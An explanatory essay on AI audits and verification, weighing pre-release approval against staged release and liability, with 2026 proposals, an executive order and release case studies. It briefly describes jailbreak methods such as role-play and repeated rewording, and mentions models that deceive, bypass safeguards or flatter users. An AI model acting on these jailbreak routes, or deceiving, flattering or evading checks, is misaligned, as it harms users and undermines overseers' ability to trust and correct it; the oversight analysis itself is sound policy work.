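# Whether AI audits and verification should come before or after deployment

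## Audits, verification and the stages of deployment

In an AI audit, independent examiners with access to non-public information assess an AI system, or the company that develops it, against stated claims or standards. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) traces the field to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made an early proposal that developers of advanced AI give outside auditors privileged and secure access to private company information, so that the auditors could check the company's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. There were no settled techniques for doing this at the time.

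Much of the present disagreement is about whether independent checks on an AI system must be complete, and the institutions that carry them out must exist, before anyone deploys the system. The dispute centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

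### Evaluation, audit and verification

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, though Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any activity that measures a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit draws on evaluations, documents, logs and interviews with staff, and ends in a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Verification means establishing that a claim is true or a commitment has been kept without relying on the word of the party that made it. Auditors verify claims as part of their work, so the terms overlap. "Verification" is also used in writing about agreements between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies it to processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules.

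Suppose a developer claims its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. To evaluate this claim, testers might send the model a thousand requests for malicious code and count the refusals. They would probably also try red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get round a model's safeguards. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning among the methods used in red-teaming.

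A model's refusal rate can mislead because attackers can reword refused requests and try again. If a model refused 99% of requests, and each rewording of a refused request had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 rewordings would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure only illustrates how much the risk from a persistent attacker can differ from the rate for single requests. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also said in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

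An auditor would check the assumptions behind the developer's claim, including whether the company tested the version that customers use, with the same filters, and whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely settle such points, so their definition of an audit requires deep access to non-public information. The auditor might read the test logs, question the engineers, and run new attacks on the production model. Testing a second version with few safeguards would also be useful, because if a model refuses every request, the auditor cannot measure how much it would help an attacker after a successful jailbreak.

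The auditor also needs a standard, because "refuses to help" could mean that the model will not write working malware or that it will not explain how a firewall works. Checking a company against its own promises has limited value when it has promised little, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards and informal best practice as well.

A verifier would start by distrusting the developer. Suppose a developer has promised a regulator or a foreign government that none of its models helps with cyberattacks. The regulator or government would want to know whether that is still true next month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of work into two tasks. First, the verifier must check the developer's declared uses of computing power, by confirming that the declared model produced the outputs attributed to it and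 has the properties the developer reports. Second, the verifier must establish that there are no undeclared uses, such as a second copy of the model running without safeguards in another data centre.

For both tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two on devices outside the chips that would intercept network traffic or measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence work. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the hardware. The scheme covers only large operations, with thousands of chips running for months, so it would probably miss one unsafeguarded copy on a few machines.

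The three checks can produce different results for the same model. The model may pass every refusal test, but an auditor may find that the company tested a version it never sold. Even a careful audit may miss a copy of the model that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

### What verification needs in order to work

AI audits require verification infrastructure, which consists of qualified auditors, standards, secure access, logs, measuring tools, and someone with the power to act on the results.

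Auditors need to understand machine learning as well as law, governance and standards, and firms that check AI systems struggle to find staff with this combination, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Auditors also need independence, but the term "third-party" is used inconsistently, so readers cannot tell from it who is paying. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" even when the developer pays the auditor, though they want other ways of paying explored urgently.

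Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested frontier models before release. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Testing a model is narrower than auditing the company behind it, though the same body could in principle do both.

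Standards define what counts as passing an audit. The UK government calls technical standards the bedrock of quality assurance and says that those for AI are still developing. Access determines what the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while white-box access includes the weights (the learned numerical values that make up the model), the architecture and the training data. Companies hesitate to grant white-box access because they worry about trade secrets and security. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must still take on trust.

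Logs record which model ran, when, with what settings and with how much computing power. Without them, an auditor who arrives in June cannot reconstruct what happened in March. Measuring tools include test sets, monitoring software and the devices that Baker and colleagues describe. The remaining component is the power to act on a bad finding, which a developer could otherwise ignore. A regulator may be able to fine a company or stop a release, an insurer can raise a premium, and a large customer can refuse to buy.

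### From training to later updates

The period before deployment includes several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose system into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment and release, and monitoring and updates. These stages overlap in practice, so questions of timing are easier to answer by looking at who can use the model at each point.

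Nobody uses a model for ordinary work during training. Pre-training takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines its behaviour, with developers alternating between adjusting the model and testing it. Before training begins, an auditor can examine only plans, data and security. Midway through, an auditor can examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, but the finished model may behave differently. Some outsiders now work at this stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives four evaluators access to material such as checkpoints, source code and training data, and one of them analyses models during training runs.

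The next stage is internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Employees may use the model to write code or to help build its successor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that such use faces limited outside oversight. The internal version can also differ from the one that customers later receive. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists a different configuration, privileged access and high-stakes applications as distinguishing features of internal deployment. A rule requiring an audit before internal deployment would therefore apply to a model that has no customers and that the public may not know exists.

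OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a progression from research in isolated environments to internal deployment and then external deployment, with a safety review before each move. These reviews are pre-deployment checks, but they are not audits because the company and its own oversight bodies conduct them, not an independent examiner.

In a staged release, the developer widens access to a model step by step, with checks between the steps. One such step is limited release, which opens the model to selected partners. An audit before limited release can draw on employees' experience with the model, and an audit between limited and general release can also draw on the partners' experience. A later audit therefore has more evidence to use, but more people will have used the model before any auditor has examined it.

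General release opens the model to the public. Most people probably mean "before general release" when they say "before deployment", and this is the stage that pre-release approval usually targets. Under such a rule, a developer may not release a model until a named body has cleared it. By this point the developer has usually added filters, a user interface, web access or other tools, so an auditor who examined only the bare model has not examined the product. The form of release also matters. A developer can offer the model through its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

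After release, developers retrain models, alter filters and connect new tools, and each of these updates has its own pre-deployment stage. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that every finding state the conditions under which it remains valid. Between audits, developers can rely on post-release monitoring, which means watching a released model for faults, misuse and harm, with the means to correct or withdraw it.

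*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard life-cycle stages to stay compatible with existing rules. But it warns that AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, blur the boundaries between these stages, and that testing agents before deployment is a poor guide to how they behave in operation.

Legal language adds to the ambiguity. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of them. Under the broader meaning, a company required to audit a model "before deployment" might have to do so before its own engineers start working with it, perhaps months before a customer sees it.

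Mökander and colleagues propose audits at several stages instead of one: governance audits of the developer, model audits after initial training and before release, and continuous audits of the applications that other firms build on the model. They consider each necessary but none sufficient alone. They leave open who should conduct the audits and who should act on the findings, and much of the political argument is about these questions.

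### One model or a whole set of institutions

People who call for "audits first" may mean that a particular model must be audited before a particular release, or that auditors, standards and powers must exist before companies release models of that kind at all.

A country can require an independent audit of every frontier model before release, starting immediately rather than waiting for institutions to develop. It would use the few testing groups and imperfect methods it has. The early audits would be uneven, and the country would count on improving them with practice.

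Another country could do the opposite and allow no frontier release until it had trained auditors, written standards and given a regulator the power to order a withdrawal. After that, companies could release individual models without prior approval, and auditors would examine each company once a year or after an incident. Financial auditing works roughly this way. The accounting rules and the profession are already in place, and an auditor examines a firm's accounts after it has traded for the year. A country could also require both that these institutions exist first and that each model be checked before release, which is probably the slowest course, or it could require neither and leave the decision to developers.

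Whether to test each model before release is a separate question from whether to delay all releases until there is an accredited auditing profession, and evidence on one may not bear on the other. If tests before release catch serious faults, that is a reason to examine each model, but it does not by itself justify the wider delay. A shortage of qualified auditors is a reason to delay either the audit requirement or the models, but the shortage alone is not enough to determine which.

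The institutional question also depends on what the audit is for. When NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability, respondents split over whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria for all aspects. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), NTIA said that audits should at least be able to validate a developer's claims about performance, limitations and governance controls. Checking those claims takes less infrastructure than auditing against a full public standard, so a country that wants only that could start sooner.

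Mass-participation checks rely on many people taking part rather than on professional auditors. Users can test a system and report its faults, and staff and officials can refuse to carry out an order. Users can test a model only once they have access to it, and a refusal stops an order only while people are still needed to carry it out.

There are three main positions on when AI audits should take place. The first is that an independent body should audit a frontier model, and be satisfied with what it finds, before anyone outside the company can use it. The second is that developers should release a model in stages, widening access gradually and relying on monitoring and correction, because some faults appear only in use. The third is that release is too late to start, and that auditors should work from training onward, through internal deployment and every later update.

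## The case for auditing before release

The argument for approval before release has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A frontier model could cause harms that nobody can reverse.
2. A developer gains from releasing a model early, while other people bear much of the risk.
3. Governments have the most leverage over a developer before it releases the model.
4. Therefore an independent body should examine the model, and approve it, before anyone outside the company can use it.

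The premises depend on one another. If the only problem were that developers gain while others bear the risk, a government could let companies release models freely and make them pay for any damage afterwards. That would not work for a pandemic, because no company could afford the damages and paying them would not undo the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model a month early earns a company $200 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage that a month of testing would have prevented. The expected damage is $500 million, more than the company's gain, so releasing early is a net loss for society. But a company worth $5 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million and it would probably release early.

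The case for auditing before release assumes that a regulator has more leverage then, because the company needs permission to start selling. After release, customers have built products on the model and will suffer if a regulator withdraws it. Regulators still have some leverage at that point. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model worldwide days after launch, which worked because the model ran on servers under the company's control. The premise is much stronger for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them.

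The argument also assumes, though its advocates do not always say so, that a few weeks of testing can find the dangers that matter. A columnist in Semafor's *View* wrote that there was little expectation that anyone could truly certify a model as safe.

Advocates give different reasons for auditing before release. Anthropic (2026) relies mostly on irreversibility, and chose the four risks in its legislative framework because the harm would be severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis puts more weight on incentives, describing a commercial and geopolitical race in which progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies.

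Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's argument, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), rests mainly on leverage. They want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to combine their markets and admit only models that have passed mandatory tests before deployment. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton (2026) also warns of irreversible harm, but his complaint about the present US system is that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time.

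### From licences to preflight tests

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early and detailed case for government control over releases. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons for regulating frontier models: dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone expecting or noticing them, it is hard to stop people misusing a deployed model, and capabilities can spread quickly to people who will ignore the safeguards. The argument depends mainly on irreversibility, because a regulator who acts late may find that the capability has already spread.

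They doubted that self-regulation would be enough and considered "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". Under a licence to deploy, a company could train any model but would need permission to release it. Under a licence to develop, it would need permission before training, when there is no model to test. The word "potentially" suggests they were less sure about licensing development. They also considered a supervisory authority that could punish breaches of safety standards.

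Under their proposed standards, a risk assessment could lead to unrestricted deployment, deployment with extra safeguards, or no deployment. They wanted the rules to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, since nobody knows which ones do until someone has tested them. They admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a law.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a simpler request to the US Senate in the same year. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he recalls that when Senator Kennedy asked for his most urgent suggestion, he named "preflight testing" of models before large-scale deployment. He wanted the tests to be independent, transparent and ideally mandatory, perhaps with a cost-benefit analysis like the one US regulators apply to medicines. He writes that the senators seemed receptive but nothing happened.

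In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives one explanation for the delay. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the dangers that mattered. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. Amodei changed his position in 2026, largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he believes showed that frontier models are a real threat to cybersecurity.

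By July, Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to scrutinise frontier models before the public could use them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment, whereas the government can under Anthropic's plan.

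### Three proposals from 2026

Amodei based his June proposal on the US aviation regulator. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the assessment showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

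The framework Anthropic published alongside the essay is more detailed and less strict. It would cover developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review.

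A government agency would then look for specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the options Anthropic offers policymakers, the agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. But the agency would not have to clear each model before launch, so a company could release a dangerous model between two reports, and the ban would apply to its next one. In his essay, Amodei argues for approval before release, but his company's framework is closer to a periodic audit backed by a power to stop later launches.

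In a plan published in July, Hassabis called for the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms under government oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power. The body would write the tests and run them with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. The tests would cover cyber and biological threats, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Eventually the body would keep some tests secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

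The body would define frontier models by their benchmark scores, which would include foreign and open-weight models and exclude most start-ups and universities. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

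Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests are good enough to be compulsory. This gap is serious because he argues that competition pushes companies to move too fast, and a company under that pressure could skip a voluntary test. He hopes the prestige of the "frontier" label will persuade companies to take part. TechCentral, a technology news site, points out that he has not explained how a US body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models.

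Third Way's proposal, which Sexton published in August, is the closest of the three to approval in the strict sense. Review would be mandatory, and a model that failed could not go on public sale. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before general release. Decisions to block or release would be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible, and officials would consult the intelligence agencies about classified threats. Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after release.

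Sexton leaves open who would do the reviewing. One candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which could easily use classified information but might act slowly and would answer to the White House. Another option is independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the government. They might work faster and be harder for politicians to control, but the companies they audit would pay them. He also criticises the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create IVOs, because it never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

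| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who pays | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | The government, perhaps only through the courts | Government or a pooled fund | The essay proposes blocking or reversing the release; the framework offers fines, a ban on further releases and limits on use |
| Hassabis | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass the body's tests | Mostly industry | No penalty at first; later, no deployment in the US market |
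| Sexton, using CAISI | CAISI | CAISI | Congress | No public release, under a time-bound decision |
| Sexton, using IVOs | Licensed private auditors | The auditors or the Commerce Secretary, depending on the law | The developers | No public release, under a time-bound decision |

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed an order on testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), before any of these proposals appeared. Section 3 gave a group of departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold.

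Second, they had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days are therefore counted back from the limited release, not the public one. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August. The firms would have a month before the public release to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

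The benchmarks are much narrower than the tests that Amodei or Hassabis wants. They measure whether a model is good enough at cyber operations to count as covered, and they do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The order sets no safety standard that a covered model must meet and attaches no consequence to a worrying result. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use this section to create a licence, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

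Taking part may be less voluntary than it looks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, found no penalty for staying out. But they warned that companies that did so might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

Trump's executive order allows the government up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in the May draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, and TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* both report this cut, and BGR adds that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved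 AI Executive Order*, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, both describe the signed text as nearly identical to the May draft. None of these accounts mentions any evidence about how long adequate testing takes, so the 30-day limit looks like the product of bargaining.

### What had happened by December 2026

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House kept it secret. In early August an official told CBS News that it was complete but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner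 (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* basic points that were still unclear, including which models it covers.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order disclaims licensing. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes events that might support the label. In the two months after Trump signed the order, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 through a two-week restricted rollout, and nobody published the criteria for choosing the organisations that got access. De Mooy thinks companies probably went along with the government because resisting would have been worse for them. If she is right, the United States has had a form of pre-release control since the summer, but without published standards that outsiders could use to judge whether it works.

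The administration turned to audits of companies on 29 September, when Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation for now.

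CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline is tied to a model's release, so a company could meet both and still launch a model that no outsider had examined.

Hassabis wanted his standards body running before the end of the year, and his plan quickly won praise from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body. Nobody appears to have founded one by early December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up running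 Google's AI work in August and planned to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace, but their drafters did not intend them to shape future regulation.

### Industry capture and political misuse

One objection to pre-release approval is that companies could come to control the body that grants it, or that politicians could use it to reward friends and punish opponents.

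In May, the administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan the reviews. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a group designed together with the companies under review could not be independent, and that a review without consequences was not meaningful oversight. Independent staff would also be hard to find, since nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector and most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, made a similar point about Hassabis's plan, warning that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while giving governments cover (quoted in TechCentral).

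Hassabis proposes putting independent technical experts on the board and developing tests that the companies have not seen. Marcus welcomed the role for independent experts, partly because the US government was considering taking a stake in AI companies, which would give it a conflict of interest too. Anthropic goes further, suggesting that evaluators should have to certify their independence and perhaps wait before taking a job with a developer. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A pooled fund would keep evaluators from depending on a single client, although the industry as a whole might still be paying them.

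The worry about politics grew after the Fable 5 suspension. The R Street Institute, another think tank, warned that the government could now use export controls against "any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient". Anthropic, whose model was suspended, had proposed in its framework to limit the agency's power. The agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and it might have to ask a court to impose any remedy.

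Protecting audits from political interference can make them more vulnerable to industry influence. If an agency must rely on an evaluator's findings rather than its own assessment, a hostile president has less room to punish a company, but a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework reduces this problem by letting the agency reject an evaluator that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. Industry funding similarly makes Hassabis's body less dependent on politicians but more dependent on the companies.

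Sexton replies that political interference is already here, because the government can halt a model and play favourites without an approval law. He thinks a statutory process with known rules would at least be more predictable. This is a good answer to the claim that approval would introduce interference, but it does not show that approval would reduce it, because the government would keep its export-control powers. Under any of the proposals, it would help to adopt De Mooy's suggestion that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep only its testing methods secret. For decades, US export rules similarly made public the strength of encryption they covered. With published thresholds, companies would know when a review applied to them, and outsiders would be more likely to notice if officials treated two similar models differently.

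## The case for releasing in stages and checking in use

People who favour staged release doubt that any gatekeeper can know enough before launch to make a good decision. They would rather let the developer learn from use at each stage, and rely on the threat of lawsuits, lost customers and withdrawal of the product to keep the developer careful. They also fear that a law written now would commit everyone to today's tests, which may turn out to be poor.

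The argument for staged release is most convincing for faults that are rare or that depend on how users behave. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. A tester who ran 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If the public held ten million conversations a day, the fault would appear about ten times a day.

More testing before release would not solve the whole problem, because users change what a system does. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment. The data a system receives drifts from its training data, and people adapt to its outputs and find unplanned uses for it. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse within a day of its launch in 2016, after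 users taught it to. Vadlamani and colleagues add that companies can engineer a good test result, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

This is a position paper, so it does not measure how often tests miss something important. Vadlamani and colleagues want audits both during development and after deployment, so their paper gives little support for dropping the early check. They also concede that repairs after launch are difficult, because the developer has no time to retrain the whole model. Some repairs are quick, as when OpenAI rolled back a 2025 update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. But learning from use is acceptable only when the harm is small, and it would not be acceptable to learn from a pandemic that a model helps with biological weapons.

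### Three staged releases

Staged release became well known in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published the second in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI and several outside groups studied the risk between stages, and OpenAI published the results. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the second version, 6.72 for the third and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised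 the largest model's text about 95% of the time. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

The case supports staged release because OpenAI used what it learned at one stage to decide on the next. But OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could not have reversed any of the four steps. In August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, and after that OpenAI gained less by withholding the original. The absence of misuse in 2019 is also weak evidence about models that can do far more than write paragraphs.

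In April 2026 Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by giving it only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The partners could repair their own systems before attackers had anything as capable. A stage like this is useful even if the developer learns nothing from it, because the world is safer by the time the next stage begins. But Mythos Preview also turned Amodei towards compulsory testing, which is awkward for this position.

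OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages and limited which functions each group could use. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. In a few days, OpenAI could notice an obvious jailbreak but probably not a patient attacker. Withholding functions is also less secure than withholding a model, because a user who gets past the safeguards may reach the functions reserved for testers.

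GPT-2 is probably still the clearest case of a developer publishing what it had learned between stages and explaining how that affected its next decision. The case for staged release would be stronger if developers did the same for more dangerous models.

### Rules written too early

The second claim is that early rules lock in bad methods. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) made this argument about the European Union's AI Act in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The Act borrows from product safety law, which starts from possible harms and works backwards to precautions. That approach suits a toy or a lift, but a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a regulator cannot list the harms in advance.

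Their best example is a draft requirement that training data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". To know that a dataset contains no errors, a developer would already need to know the truth about everything in it. The truth also changes, so a dataset that was complete last year goes out of date. They were equally sceptical of the Act's requirement for human oversight. A large system produces too many outputs for people to check, checking only a sample misses rare failures, and people may react too slowly to prevent the harm.

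They would instead punish harmful outcomes and divide the liability between the developer and the deployer, the business that uses the system. Their example is a car park that reads number plates. If the country changes its plate design and the system stops working, the developer should have updated it. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. Both firms should be liable when users manipulate a chatbot that keeps learning from them, because both can do something about it. Both would also have to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and the developer could not shift that duty to its customers by contract.

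The criticism of the data rule was sound, and the final Act requires error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible". But this change also shows that legislators can fix a bad rule before it takes effect. The alternative works best for harms that someone can correct, such as a biased credit score or a false search result. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that society may still want to ban some systems in advance.

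Giving deployers a large share of the liability may also become harder to defend. Deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, and they often know much less about a model than its developer does. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the history of nuclear power, puts more of the liability on developers.

### When liability works better than regulation

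In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) examined when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand. He argued that the choice depends on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into equations. A firm spends *x* on care. An accident then happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as the firm spends more, and causes harm *h*. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm:

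*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

The firm has assets *y*, and if it causes harm, victims sue it with probability *q*. It cannot pay more than it has, so it minimises a different total:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The firm therefore takes as much care as it would if the harm were *q* × min(*h*, *y*). For example, a firm with $60 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm and has a 50% chance of being sued acts as if the harm were $30 billion. If doubling its spending on care would halve the risk, it will spend about 55% of what it should, and the accident will be about 1.8 times as likely as it should be.

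Regulation also goes wrong because the regulator does not know how much harm each firm could do. It sets one standard, suited to the average firm, so safe firms spend too much on care and dangerous firms spend too little.

**Knowledge** favours liability for frontier developers. The developer has the training data, the internal test results and the engineers, and a regulator would depend on it for much of its information. But governments know some things that developers do not, such as what hostile states are planning, and Shavell shows in an extension of his model that a standard can correct firms that underestimate a risk because they lack such information. Developers may also misjudge what they do know. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfident founders among the industry's problems, though he works for a company that insures AI and has an interest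 in showing that developers need outside discipline.

**Ability to pay** depends on the size of the harm. Trout takes about $20 billion to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and asks whether developers could pay that much. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. They are much richer than the $5 billion company imagined in the case for approval, so liability for harms of this size should give them a real reason to be careful.

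Smaller developers are less certain to pay. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which gives it another way to raise money, but investors would be reluctant to buy shares in a company facing ruinous claims. Not all the wealth that a listing creates is available to pay the company's debts, either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), nearly 600 Anthropic employees made more than $100 million each, or roughly $60 billion in total, which victims who sued the company could not normally claim.

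Insurance would not fully cover the largest harms. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer pays for a single error. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This condition therefore favours regulation for those risks.

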